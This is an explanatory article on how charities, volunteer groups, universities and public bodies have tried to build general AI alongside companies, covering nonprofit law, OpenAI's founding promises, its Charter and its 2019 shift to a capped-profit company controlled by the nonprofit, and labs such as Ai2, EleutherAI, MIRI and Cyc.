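# Nonprofit and academic efforts to build general AI alongside commercial labs

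## What makes an AI lab nonprofit, and what does that prevent?

General AI, often called AGI, is artificial intelligence that can do most intellectual or economically valuable work at least as well as people. Companies now have most of the money and staff devoted to building it. Since 2000, charities, volunteer groups, universities and public bodies have also tried to build general AI, or at least models that rank among the most capable of their time, often promising to do so more safely or more openly than a company would. The best known is OpenAI, which began in 2015 as a charity and now consists of a company and the charity that controls it, the OpenAI Foundation. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) in Seattle has stayed a charity. EleutherAI started as a group of volunteers on a chat server, and the Swiss AI Initiative trains its models on a public supercomputer.

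A nonprofit lab may sell services, pay its staff well and end the year with a surplus. It has no owners, so it has nobody to distribute that surplus to.

### Where the surplus may go

Lawyers call this rule the nondistribution constraint. It bars a nonprofit corporation from issuing stock, paying dividends to investors or distributing profits to the people who control it, according to *Protection and Regulation of Nonprofits and Charitable Assets* (Carlson and Calder, 2018), a chapter of the handbook that the US state attorneys general publish about their own powers.

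Suppose a nonprofit lab takes in $60 million from grants and fees and spends $50 million. It may use the remaining $10 million to raise salaries, buy compute (the computing power that trains and runs AI models) or build a reserve for a bad year. It may not pay any of it as a dividend to its founder, directors or donors.

Federal tax law also imposes this ban on charities with 501(c)(3) status, which exempts an organisation from income tax and lets its donors deduct their gifts. According to the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax agency, no part of such a charity's net earnings may benefit a private shareholder or individual. A lab that incorporates as a nonprofit must still apply for this status.

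The constraint is weakest on pay. A charity may pay "reasonable" compensation, and Carlson and Calder concede that the law draws no clear line between a high salary and a disguised payout. Because companies bid very high for AI researchers, a nonprofit lab can defend very high salaries as the market rate. The constraint therefore does less than it might seem to keep individuals from getting rich, although it does stop them from owning a share of the lab's future profits.

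The ban on stock also limits how a nonprofit lab can raise money. An investor who puts a billion dollars into a lab normally wants a share of its future earnings, which a charity cannot sell. The charity has to rely on gifts, grants, loans and fees, or set up a subsidiary that can take investors, as OpenAI did in 2019.

The legal scholar Henry Hansmann gave the classic explanation of why anyone would want to work under such a rule. Customers who cannot judge what they are getting have reason to trust a seller who cannot pocket the savings from skimping. *A New Theory of Purposeful Enterprise* (2025), on the CLS Blue Sky Blog of Columbia Law School, disputes how much this still explains. Most dental practices are for-profit even though patients can hardly judge a dentist's work, and nonprofit colleges thrive even though applicants can now learn a good deal about universities from rankings.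 The post gives more weight to an organisation's purpose, which matters for AI labs because a company can adopt a purpose too.

### What a charity has to publish

In return for its tax status, a US charity must let the public inspect its annual return, usually Form 990, for three years, according to the IRS's *Public disclosure and availability of exempt organization returns and applications*. The return covers income, spending and the pay of senior people. The charity must also make its original application for exemption and the supporting documents available. Anyone who asks in person should usually get copies at once, and anyone who writes should get them within 30 days.

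Most charities do not have to name their donors. None of this paperwork covers models either, so a lab can meet all of these duties without disclosing what it trained, what data it used, or what went wrong in testing.

### Who holds a charity to its purpose

Besides obeying the ban on payouts, a charity must use its assets for its stated purpose. The idea comes from the charitable trust, which arises when someone shows an intention to devote property to a charitable purpose. Whoever then holds the property must manage it solely for that purpose. Because a charitable trust benefits the community at large, it has no named beneficiaries who can go to court if the trustee cheats them, as a private trust does.

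Carlson and Calder write that in most states, only the attorney general has standing (the legal right to bring a case) to sue directors who misuse charitable funds. A court may remove directors, appoint a receiver or dissolve the corporation. The California Code's *Supervision of Trustees and Fundraisers for Charitable Purposes Act* (2024) gives the attorney general primary responsibility for protecting charitable assets in that state, where OpenAI has its headquarters.

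The law is strictest about a charity's assets. According to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General's Guide for Charities*, a charity's directors may close it down but cannot take its assets back, which must go to another nonprofit with the same or a similar purpose. A California charity that holds assets needs the attorney general's written consent to become a business, and must certify that all its charitable assets will pass to another charity.

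Nonprofit law constrains a lab's conduct only loosely. An attorney general has no power to run a charity day to day, and courts judge directors by a lenient standard, the business judgment rule. Directors must inform themselves, act with ordinary prudence and reasonably believe that they are serving the organisation. A board that carefully discussed a risky model release and then approved it would probably be safe from a lawsuit, even if the release turned out badly. A challenge would most likely rest on the directors' duty to follow the charity's mission, but missions in this field tend to be broad enough to cover most decisions.

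Enforcement is also limited. Goodwin argues in *Donor Standing to Enforce Charitable Gifts* that attorneys general find it virtually impossible to monitor how each charity uses restricted gifts. *Allocating State Authority Over Charitable Nonprofit Organizations*, an essay by a Notre Dame law professor, accepts that there is little oversight but doubts that much wrongdoing goes undetected, since nobody has the data to show it. The essay favours the modest change of letting donors of large gifts sue to enforce explicit written terms.

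Donors generally cannot enforce a charitable trust unless its terms allow them to, according to the CALI textbook chapter *Supervision/Enforcement of Charitable Trusts*. Elon Musk, who gave OpenAI $38 million in its early years and later founded a rival, tested that rule in a federal court in California. Fortune (2025) reported that the judge thought the case depended on whether Musk's gifts had created a trust. If they had, the judge was inclined to block OpenAI's plan to free its company from the nonprofit's control; if not, Musk had no standing. In January 2026 the judge sent the case to a jury, reasoning that barring Musk from suing because he had given through an intermediary would weaken the enforcement of many charitable trusts, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk* (2026). In May the jury found that Musk had sued too late,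 and the judge dismissed the claims, according to Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026). The jury never reached the trust question, so it is still unsettled whether an early donor can hold an AI lab to its founding promises.

### The legal forms

Several arrangements fall between a pure charity and an ordinary company. The term "public benefit corporation" often causes confusion because its meaning varies by state. In California it is a nonprofit, the usual form for a charity, but in Delaware, where many large US companies incorporate, it is a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose against shareholders' interests. From here on, "public benefit corporation", or PBC, has the Delaware meaning.

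The Delaware Code requires a PBC's directors to balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the public benefit named in its charter. If the directors get that balance wrong, section 367 of the Code (2023) allows stockholders to sue but not the other people affected. The stockholders who sue must together own at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, the lesser of 2% of the shares and $2 million worth. According to a law casebook on H2O, a platform for free legal textbooks, an ordinary company's stockholders face no such minimum when they sue on its behalf.

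A PBC can add its own safeguards. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, created a special class of shares for a body of trustees. The trustees elect one of five directors at first and eventually three, a majority, according to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023). Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes the trustees as five people with no financial stake in the company.

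A nonprofit can also control a company. Eldar and Orberg, in the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, define nonprofit control as decisive influence over a for-profit subsidiary, typically through a majority of votes or the power to appoint the board. Novo Nordisk, Ikea, Carlsberg and Rolex all have such owners, so OpenAI's arrangement is less unusual than it looks. OpenAI's company is a public benefit corporation, and Microsoft received 27% of it in the October 2025 restructuring.

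The table uses US rules for charities and companies. The answers for consortia and state institutes vary by country and founding agreement, so those rows show only the usual pattern.

| Form | Who appoints the board | Who may receive profit | Who can sue over its conduct | AI example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charity | Usually the sitting directors choose their successors | Nobody | The attorney general; fellow directors in most states; donors rarely | Ai2 |
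| Volunteer collective | Often no board; organisers lead by custom | No owners, so no dividends | The attorney general, if it raises charitable money; outsiders can sue members personally | EleutherAI before it incorporated |
| University or public consortium | The member institutions | Nobody | Partners and funders, under their agreements | Swiss AI Initiative |
| State-backed institute | Government sponsors, often with partner institutions | Normally nobody | Mainly the state | Beijing Academy of AI |
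| Nonprofit controlling a company | The nonprofit's board appoints the company's board | The company's shareholders, including the nonprofit | The attorney general over the nonprofit; shareholders over the company | OpenAI |
| PBC | Stockholders, unless special shares give others a vote | Stockholders | Stockholders above the minimum holding | Anthropic |
| Ordinary company | Stockholders | Stockholders | Any stockholder, on the company's behalf | Google DeepMind, through its parent Alphabet |

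### Nonprofit, open and safe

Nonprofit status concerns who may receive a lab's money, openness concerns what the lab gives away, and safety concerns the care it takes to find and limit harm before and after a release. People often treat the three as the same thing, and OpenAI's name and founding story encouraged this.

AI models differ in how open they are. A closed model runs on its maker's servers, and users pay for access. A lab that releases open weights publishes the model's trained parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so that anyone can run or alter it. A fully open model also comes with its training data, code and evaluation tools, so outsiders can check what went into it or try to rebuild it. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the account of training data that the standard definition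 of open-source AI requires, but it also describes a Swiss public consortium that released weights, data and training code together.

Most open weights come from companies. By Mozilla's count, eight of the ten most-used models in August 2026 on OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many different models, had open weights. Chinese developers had built seven of those eight. DeepSeek, one of the leading Chinese developers, is still a company even though it publishes its weights. Publishing weights also doesn't show how carefully anyone tested the model.

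A safety mission can likewise exist without the other two. Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, left in 2024 and founded Safe Superintelligence Inc. *Can Generative AI be Egalitarian?* (Feldman, Foulds and Pan, 2025) cites it as a startup that aims to keep superintelligent AI aligned with the public benefit. It is a company, and its goal does not oblige it to publish a model. A lab that fears misuse may well have reasons not to. OpenAI withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2 for fear of misuse in February 2019, a month before it announced its for-profit arm.

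Nonprofit status alone does not commit an organization to openness or safety. A charitable foundation controls Rolex, for example, but people don't regard the watchmaker as an open-source project or a safety institute. California courts count the advancement of education as a charitable purpose, along with anything else "beneficial to the community", so an AI lab could keep its nonprofit status for decades without releasing a model or testing one for danger.

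### Training costs and racing

Money puts all these forms under strain, because a frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, is very expensive to train. Feldman and colleagues give the basic reason: models grow more powerful with more parameters, and larger models need more data to train well. The two quantities rise together, and the cost follows their product. A common rule of thumb for the number of arithmetic operations is

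operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens,

where a token is a fragment of text about the length of a short word. Take a model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens of training text. That makes 6 × 10²⁴ operations. If one chip sustains 400 trillion operations a second and rents for $2 an hour, the run takes about 4 million chip-hours and costs roughly $8 million. The imaginary lab with its $10 million surplus could just afford it. Now make both the model and the data ten times larger. The bill rises a hundredfold, to more than $800 million, or over eighty years of that surplus. Designs that use only part of the model for each token bring the figure down; failed experiments, staff and the chips needed to serve users push it up again.

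Costs on this scale make it matter who finishes first, because the leader attracts customers, researchers and the next round of funding. Racing means cutting time or care because a rival may finish first. For example, a lab is racing if it plans eight weeks of safety tests, hears that a competitor will launch in three, and releases its model after two. A lab can work fast without racing if it completes every test it planned.

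The nondistribution constraint removes one motive for rushing, the payout to owners, but charity law leaves others in place. Researchers want credit for discoveries, and funders want results. A board may also sincerely believe that the world will be safer if its own lab gets there before a careless one, and that belief can justify almost any amount of haste. Some researchers use formal models of AI races to try to estimate how much each motive matters.

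## Why did people set out to build general AI outside companies, and what did they promise?

Most of the people who tried to build general AI outside ordinary companies feared that somebody else would build it first. OpenAI's founders worried about Google, much as the American computer firms behind the main forerunner had worried about Japan in the early 1980s.

### A consortium against Japan

In 1982 Japan's trade ministry began the Fifth Generation project, a ten-year programme to develop a new type of computer suited to AI. Japanese manufacturers had already taken much of the American market in cars and consumer electronics, and US computer firms feared they would be next. A group of them founded the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation (MCC), a research consortium based in Austin, Texas, whose members pooled their money for shared projects.

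Douglas Lenat, who left Stanford to become MCC's principal scientist, recalled how it was funded in the Computer History Museum's *AI* (2018), a recorded discussion among AI veterans. About twenty large companies each paid $2 million to $3 million a year, giving MCC $40 million to $50 million annually for research that might take ten years to pay off. Competitors who pool research risk antitrust suits, so Congress passed the National Cooperative Research Act in 1984 to protect them. MCC's members wanted a return, partly through spin-off companies, and it had no charitable purpose.

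Lenat's own project there was Cyc, which he started in 1984. The leading commercial AI programs of the time, called expert systems, applied hand-written rules to a narrow field, and the builders of each new one started from nothing. Lenat wanted to write down, once, the millions of everyday facts and rules that people take for granted, such as the fact that every animal with a backbone has a mother. He thought this might make each later expert system ten or even a hundred times cheaper to build.

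MCC's member companies kept paying as long as they were worried about Japan. By the mid-1990s the Fifth Generation project was failing, and the companies had become, as Lenat put it, "more afraid of mutual fund managers than of the Japanese". Cyc left MCC at the end of 1994 and became a company, Cycorp, with Lenat as chief executive. MCC's board voted to dissolve the consortium in 2000. Cycorp later gave away part of its collection of facts, but it kept its reasoning engine's code private and withdrew the free version in 2017. By then Cyc held more than 24 million hand-written statements and was still a long way from general AI.

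### From building AI to opposing it

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI theorist aged 20, founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000 with money from the entrepreneurs Brian and Sabine Atkins. The charity planned to build smarter-than-human AI itself, as soon as possible. Yudkowsky later said he had assumed that a sufficiently intelligent machine would work out what was right and then do it. Within a few years he no longer believed this. The institute turned to studying how to give such a machine goals that people could safely live with, and in 2013 it renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

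MIRI changed course again in 2023, from technical research to policy and public persuasion. Its governance team now wants an "off switch", the legal and technical means to stop frontier AI development worldwide, followed by an internationally agreed halt that could last decades (Barnett and Scher, 2025, *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*). The paper's short history of MIRI starts with safety research and leaves out the institute's original plan to build AI.

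At least one nonprofit gave up building general AI because it came to think the project was too dangerous. The institute had unusually little to lose by stopping, though, because it had no working system, customers or investors, and its donors mostly shared its worries.

Some of the early ambition carried over to OpenCog, an open-source project that the AI researcher Ben Goertzel started in 2008 with code from his company, Novamente. The Singularity Institute paid for some of the first engineers. Goertzel wanted several AI methods, such as logical inference and the automated evolution of programs, to work on one shared store of knowledge so that the others could help when one stalled. Volunteers wrote much of the code, and grants from Hong Kong's government paid for some of the rest. OpenCog explicitly aimed for human-level AI, but it always had far less money than the big companies.

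In 2017 Goertzel and several partners tried another way to raise money. They set up SingularityNET, a marketplace where developers could sell AI services to one another, and funded it by selling a digital token. The sale raised about $36 million in roughly a minute. Such a token gives buyers no ownership or dividends, so a foundation can sell it without issuing stock. But buyers can still profit by reselling it at a higher price, so they care about the price much as shareholders do. This brings back much of the financial pressure that the nondistribution constraint is supposed to keep out.

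### "Someone other than Google"

Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, took the older route of funding a research institute himself. He founded Ai2 in 2014 to do AI research "for the common good". One of its first projects was Aristo, a program meant to pass school science exams. Allen later put in another $125 million, partly for work on common sense, the problem Lenat had taken on thirty years earlier. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *How Philanthropy Built, Lost, and Could Reclaim the A.I. Race* (2025) describes Ai2's mission and funding as similar to those of the early OpenAI. But Ai2's founders said much less than OpenAI's about who else might build general AI, and they made no promises about how they would behave in a race to build it.

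In May 2015 Sam Altman, then head of the start-up investor Y Combinator, sent Elon Musk the email that led to OpenAI. Altman wrote that humanity would almost certainly not stop developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he thought it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". Google had bought DeepMind, the best-known lab working on general AI, the year before. The email is in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, a collection drawn from court filings and OpenAI's own posts.

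Altman's first plan tried to separate the researchers' pay from their inventions. A nonprofit would own the technology, and the staff would get stakes in Y Combinator's start-ups, so they could get rich without a reason to rush out a product. When it was unclear how to use the technology for the good of the world, five people would decide: Altman, Musk, Bill Gates, the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Musk agreed in June, but he had doubts by November, three weeks before he and the other founders launched OpenAI as a nonprofit. He thought the start-up stock muddied the incentives and suggested that an ordinary corporation with a nonprofit alongside it would probably be better.

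Altman planned a safety rule, according to a message from the same exchange that OpenAI later published. The bylaws would require the board's consent before anyone released technology that could endanger humanity, and the researchers' employment contracts would refer to the rule. This was far more definite than anything OpenAI promised in public at the time. Neither the founding announcement nor the Charter that OpenAI adopted in 2018 mentions the rule.

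In its announcement on 11 December 2015, OpenAI (2015) said it was a nonprofit mainly so that it could pursue the benefit of humanity "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". It wanted to create value for everyone rather than for shareholders. It promised to strongly encourage its researchers to publish, to share any patents with the world and to collaborate freely with other institutions. Its funders had committed $1 billion.

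Outsiders could check several of these promises, because papers and patents are public and a charity's tax returns show how much it has received. According to the Chronicle, donations to OpenAI over the first four years came to about $137 million, roughly a seventh of the $1 billion pledged. Musk had proposed the $1 billion figure three weeks before the launch, when the draft announcement said $100 million, because he worried about "sounding hopeless" next to Google and Facebook. He also offered to cover whatever the other donors did not. OpenAI did say in the announcement that it expected to spend only a tiny fraction of the money in the next few years.

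The wording on safety in OpenAI's launch announcement has since changed. Conn's *OpenAI Announced* (2015) reproduced the press release on the day, in which OpenAI wanted AI to be "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely". MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) quoted the same words from OpenAI's website a day later. The copy now on that website omits "safely".

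Willison (2026), in *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement*, compared the versions year by year and found that in 2024 OpenAI cut the statement from several sentences to one, which no longer mentioned safety or financial return. Gioino (2026), in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, linked the loss of "safely" to the company's restructuring. Such an edit matters for a charity because a regulator has to start from the stated purpose when holding directors to it, though the edit is weak evidence about how carefully a lab tests its models.

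### Recruitment

Being a nonprofit also helped OpenAI hire researchers. According to the Chronicle, co-founder Greg Brockman approached ten leading researchers with offers far below what Google or Microsoft would pay, and nine accepted. The Chronicle credits both the nonprofit status and the Charter's language about avoiding a race, but the Charter can't have influenced the founding team, since OpenAI published it more than two years later.

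The emails show more clearly how much money the researchers gave up. Founding researchers were to get $175,000 a year plus a small stake in Y Combinator's start-ups. One of them, Wojciech Zaremba, had a verbal offer of about $1.25 million a year from Facebook's AI lab. On launch day Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make everyone "massive counteroffers". The next day OpenAI raised each salary by $100,000 and asked staff to promise to ignore other offers. Two months later Brockman asked Musk how much to offer new recruits, and Musk replied that they should offer more and do "whatever it takes".

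OpenAI paid Ilya Sutskever, its research director, more than $1.9 million in 2016 and Ian Goodfellow more than $800,000 for about nine months of that year, according to its tax filing. Both had come from Google, and the figures include signing bonuses. Researchers were clearly willing to give up some money for the mission, but the choices of nine people in 2015 are little evidence of how long researchers will accept lower pay once companies start bidding for them.

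Openness was also part of the offer. Academic researchers build their reputations on published work, so a lab that lets them publish can attract people it could not otherwise afford. In January 2016 Sutskever wrote to Musk, Altman and Brockman that it would make sense "to start being less open" as they got closer to building AI. He said "open" meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, and that OpenAI need not share the science. He thought sharing everything was still the right strategy for the time being "for recruitment purposes", and Musk replied "Yup" to the message.

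OpenAI (2024) published the message to show that Musk had never understood the mission as a duty to open-source general AI. TheWrap's *After Elon Musk's Lawsuit, No More Illusions About OpenAI* concluded that the openness had been mostly a recruiting tactic. That goes a bit far. In March 2016 Brockman drafted an answer for a fact-checker at *Wired* with much the same reservation as the message. He wrote that giving research away was best in the short term, but that it might be better not to share a dangerous technology immediately. The founders were prepared to tell the press that the openness might end, but they kept the part about recruitment private.

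### Would openness make AI safer?

Sutskever was replying to an outside critic who had told Musk that open-sourcing AI might increase the danger to the world, and had sent him "Should AI Be Open?", a blog post by the psychiatrist Scott Alexander. In Sutskever's summary, the post's argument assumes that AI improves very suddenly once it reaches a certain level, and that a safe AI is harder to build than an unsafe one. If a careful lab has published everything, an unscrupulous group with enough hardware can then skip the hard part and build the unsafe version.

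Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, examined the question at greater length in "Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development" (2017). He treated openness as several separate choices, since a lab can share its source code, scientific findings, data, safety techniques, goals or information about its systems' capabilities. He expected more openness to be mostly good in the short term, because more people could use the technology and progress would speed up. Sharing safety techniques and goals looked good to him in the long term too.

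Bostrom was more worried about sharing source code, science and possibly capabilities. Sharing them reduces the leading developer's lead, which it may need in order to take safety precautions. A lab that is twelve months ahead could use a safety method that delays it by six months and still finish first. If publication has cut its lead to two months, it has to choose between using the method and winning. Bostrom concluded that this kind of openness could make a lab that skipped such precautions more likely to win the race.

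Bostrom's argument depends on the leader wanting to use its lead for safety. A leader might instead spend those twelve months gaining more power. He also accepted that openness makes it harder for a small group to monopolise the benefits. The answer also depends on whose interests count. People alive today could benefit from getting advanced AI sooner, but for future generations a good outcome matters far more than an early one.

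In public, OpenAI's founders had mostly emphasized the danger of concentrated power. In a draft for *Wired*, Brockman argued that if many AI agents had about the same capabilities, they could keep any single bad actor in check. This works only if defence can roughly keep up with attack. Barnett and Scher doubt that it always can, because they think some technologies, such as biological weapons, are much easier to attack with than to defend against. They expect openly released models, once capable enough, to drastically increase the risk from malicious users. The balance may be different for cyberattacks, because defenders can use the same model to find and fix weaknesses in their own software. Whether openness is safe may therefore have to be decided separately for each dangerous capability, which makes a blanket promise of either openness or secrecy hard to defend.

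### The 2018 Charter

OpenAI published its Charter in April 2018, while it was still purely a charity. The Charter defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". OpenAI said it would try to build such systems itself, but would also consider its mission fulfilled if its work helped others build them.

Under "broadly distributed benefits", OpenAI promised to use any influence over AGI for everyone's benefit and to avoid uses that harm humanity or "unduly concentrate power". The word "unduly" leaves OpenAI to judge how much concentration is too much. OpenAI also said its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity". A fiduciary duty is a legal obligation to put someone else's interests before one's own. Humanity can't sue, so enforcing this duty would fall to the attorney general. OpenAI expected to need a great deal of money and promised to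 minimise conflicts of interest among its employees and stakeholders. Outsiders can partly check this last promise, because a charity has to report certain dealings with insiders on its tax return.

OpenAI was concerned that the last stage of AGI development might become a race without time for adequate precautions. It therefore promised, under "Long-term safety" in its Charter, to "stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. The details would depend on the case, but a typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

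If every lab made and kept this promise, the labs that were behind would join the leader in the final stretch instead of racing it, and the leader could take its time. But an outsider would find it very hard to tell when the promise applied. Suppose OpenAI's staff think a rival has a 60% chance of reaching AGI within two years and that OpenAI has a 65% chance. The rival has passed the threshold, but OpenAI can reasonably say that the rival isn't ahead and carry on. The rival's staff may have made the opposite estimates and carry on too. Both sets of estimates would depend on unreleased models that only insiders have seen.

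OpenAI also decides which projects count as value-aligned. Its founders had a low opinion of their main competitor, DeepMind. In 2016 Musk wrote of DeepMind's "one mind to rule the world philosophy" and said it would be very bad news if DeepMind won. Musk had left OpenAI's board by the time of the Charter, but people at any lab that has fallen behind are likely to find fault with the values of the leading lab.

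Even a lab that sincerely tried to keep the promise could run into antitrust law, because authorities look for agreements by one competitor to stop competing with another. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argues that the possibility of antitrust action may deter labs from working together on safety, even if they would win in court. He suggests that Congress could extend existing frameworks for joint research to AI safety. The 1984 law that protected MCC's members is a precedent.

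OpenAI still cited the clause in its 2023 essay, *Planning for AGI and beyond*, as one way its structure gave it the right incentives. Altman (2026) left it out of a new list of principles, *Our principles*. Desmarais (2026) pointed out the omission in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing*. Altman wrote instead that there would be periods when OpenAI needed to work with governments, international agencies and other AGI projects to solve serious problems "before proceeding further". That could mean slowing down, but it doesn't commit OpenAI to stepping aside for another project. Altman promised in the same document to be transparent about when, how and why OpenAI's principles change, but gave no reason for dropping this one. The old Charter was still on OpenAI's website in June 2026, so it is unclear whether the clause still applies.

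OpenAI's view of competition has also shifted. In 2018 it presented competition in the late stages of AGI development mainly as a threat to safety. In November 2026, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman wrote that commercial competition gives people choice and "helps prevent a concentration of power". They also called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

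The third heading, "technical leadership", is the easiest to check, because anyone can compare published models. OpenAI said it had to be "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" because policy work and safety advocacy would not be enough. This commitment is in tension with the promise to stop competing, since a lab that must stay at the front to have any influence always has a reason to believe that it should not be the one to step aside.

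In the Charter's section on "cooperative orientation", OpenAI promised to work with other institutions and to provide public goods, which then included publishing most of its research. It also warned that "safety and security concerns" would reduce its publishing in future. Ten months later OpenAI held back the full GPT-2 over worries that Altman now calls misplaced, although he credits them with leading OpenAI to its present strategy of releasing systems step by step and learning from their use. When GPT-4 came out, Fortune (2023) noted how little OpenAI had revealed about the model's inner workings. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 gave the competitive landscape as a reason alongside safety, whereas the Charter had mentioned only safety and security. Outsiders usually cannot verify a lab's reasons for publishing less.

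### EleutherAI's answer to secrecy

GPT-3, which OpenAI announced in 2020, made secrecy a practical problem for other researchers. People could apply to use the model through OpenAI's servers but could not download it or look inside it. Volunteers on the chat platform Discord set out to build an open alternative and called themselves EleutherAI, after the Greek word for freedom. They incorporated as a nonprofit in early 2023.

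Stella Biderman, who now leads the organisation, told the Chronicle that the leading research institute "didn't seem to value giving people access". She objected on grounds of safety as much as fairness. Researchers who want to find out how a model fails, what biases it has or how it might affect society need to run their own experiments on it. A developer that sets the terms of access can "control who can do what studies", including studies that might embarrass it. Secrecy meant to prevent misuse of a dangerous model can therefore also hide the model's faults.

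In his 2026 principles, Altman also warns against a future in which a few companies control general AI, and says he wants to put it "in the hands of as many people as possible." But he mainly means that people can use OpenAI's products, whereas EleutherAI's founders wanted researchers to be able to study a model's internals without asking its maker.

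## How did OpenAI pass from a charity to a company controlled by one?

Donors pledged $1 billion to OpenAI but gave about $137 million in its first four years, or roughly $34 million a year. Musk gave more than a quarter of that total. In 2017, Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker funded mainly by Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, promised $30 million over three years and received a seat on OpenAI's board. OpenAI named its main donors at its launch but didn't disclose how much each had pledged, so outsiders can't tell who gave less than they promised.

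OpenAI's budget of $34 million a year was large for a research charity, but in 2017 it spent about a quarter of that, $7.9 million, on cloud computing alone. DeepMind's total expenses that year were around $440 million, and Google could cover DeepMind's losses indefinitely.

### Musk's terms in 2017

In early 2017 the founders tried to work out how much compute general AI might need. According to OpenAI's 2024 account of its dispute with Musk, they concluded that building it would take billions of dollars a year, far more than they could expect from donors. In August an OpenAI program beat a top professional at a one-on-one version of the video game *Dota 2*, and Musk wrote to the others that it was time for the next step. By then Musk, Altman, Brockman and Sutskever were discussing a for-profit company.

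The founders could not agree on who would control the planned for-profit company. Musk wanted most of the shares, initial control of the board and the job of chief executive. He wrote in September that he would "unequivocally have initial control", though he expected this to change quickly as the board grew. That month, an aide registered a public benefit corporation to serve as the new company.

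On 20 September Sutskever and Brockman emailed Musk and Altman. They told Musk that his terms gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI", which OpenAI existed to prevent. They also asked Altman why the title of chief executive mattered so much to him. Musk answered that the discussions were over. He said the others could either leave and start something of their own or continue with OpenAI as a nonprofit, and that he would stop funding it until they firmly committed to stay. Altman wrote the next day that he was still enthusiastic about the nonprofit structure.

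The exchange became important evidence in Musk's later lawsuit, and it is awkward for both sides. Musk had wanted a for-profit company himself, so he could hardly object to the form itself. But he had also made clear that unless he controlled the company, he would fund only a nonprofit. That autumn, Brockman wrote in private notes, later disclosed in the lawsuit, that he did not want to say they were committed to the nonprofit. If they set up a company three months later, he wrote, "then it was a lie".

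Early in 2018 the founders considered selling a digital token, as SingularityNET had just done. Musk refused to support this because he thought OpenAI would lose its credibility. He preferred to attach OpenAI to Tesla, his car company, which would fund it. The others declined, and Musk left the board in February. At the end of the year he wrote to them that even several hundred million dollars would not be enough.

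### The capped-profit company

In March 2019 OpenAI's nonprofit board created OpenAI LP, a partnership that could take investors' money but that the board controlled. Only a minority of the directors could hold stakes in the partnership, and those who did could not vote on decisions where the investors' interests might conflict with the mission.

OpenAI also capped what investors could earn. First-round investors could receive up to 100 times their investment, and anything above that would go to the nonprofit. An investor who put in $10 million, for example, could receive at most $1 billion. If her share of the profits came to $600 million, she would keep all of it. If it came to $5 billion, she would keep $1 billion and the nonprofit would get the other $4 billion.

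A hundredfold return is exceptional even in venture capital, so the cap would hardly matter unless general AI turned out to be as lucrative as the founders thought it might be. OpenAI said it expected to offer later investors lower multiples. Press reports in 2023 put Microsoft's limit at about $92 billion in profit on top of its $13 billion investment, and the limit for the other investors at about $150 billion in total. *The Economist* reported the same year that OpenAI had agreed to let the cap rise by 20% a year from 2025. At that rate, a 100-fold limit would grow to about 600-fold in ten years.

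The nonprofit moved some of its assets into the new company. OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), a letter from its lawyers to California's attorney general, says the nonprofit got a capped stake of its own in return, at a price based on an independent valuation. This was in addition to its claim to everything above the caps. The letter also stresses that OpenAI had warned investors that its duty to the mission came before profit and that it might never make a profit.

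Unlike the charity that controlled it, the company could pay investors and give its staff a stake. OpenAI's lawyers called this arrangement quite normal and pointed to Mozilla, where a foundation controls the company that develops the Firefox browser. But the Mozilla Foundation owns all of that company, while OpenAI soon had a very large outside shareholder.

### What Microsoft paid for

Microsoft invested $1 billion in the capped-profit company in July 2019, about seven times what donors had given OpenAI in four years. It invested more in 2021 and agreed to a much larger investment, reportedly $10 billion, in January 2023, bringing its total commitments to about $13 billion. Much of this was computing time on Azure, Microsoft's own cloud service, rather than cash.

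In return, OpenAI had to run its models on Azure, and Microsoft could build them into its own products. Microsoft reportedly also got a fifth of OpenAI's revenue and would get three quarters of any profits until it had recovered its investment. Unusually, the licence did not cover general AI, and OpenAI's nonprofit board would decide when the company had built it. The board could therefore, in principle, have cut off OpenAI's biggest investor from the company's most valuable product.

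Critics argued that Microsoft controlled OpenAI in practice. OpenAI replied that Microsoft had never held a voting seat on the nonprofit's board, and that its non-voting observer had stayed less than a year, until July 2024. That answers the question of formal control. But according to OpenAI's lawyers, Microsoft also supplied the custom-built supercomputers on which OpenAI trained its models, which gave it a good deal of influence without any votes.

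### Was there another way to raise the money?

OpenAI's main defence of the 2019 change is that it had no realistic alternative. Its lawyers told the attorney general that GPT-3 had needed over 17,000 times as much compute as GPT-1, which came out two years earlier. They argued that without capital for computers and salaries, OpenAI would have fallen behind companies with no duty to the public, and those companies would have ended up controlling general AI. In 2025 Meta planned to spend up to $65 billion on AI and Google $75 billion, which is more than any charity raises.

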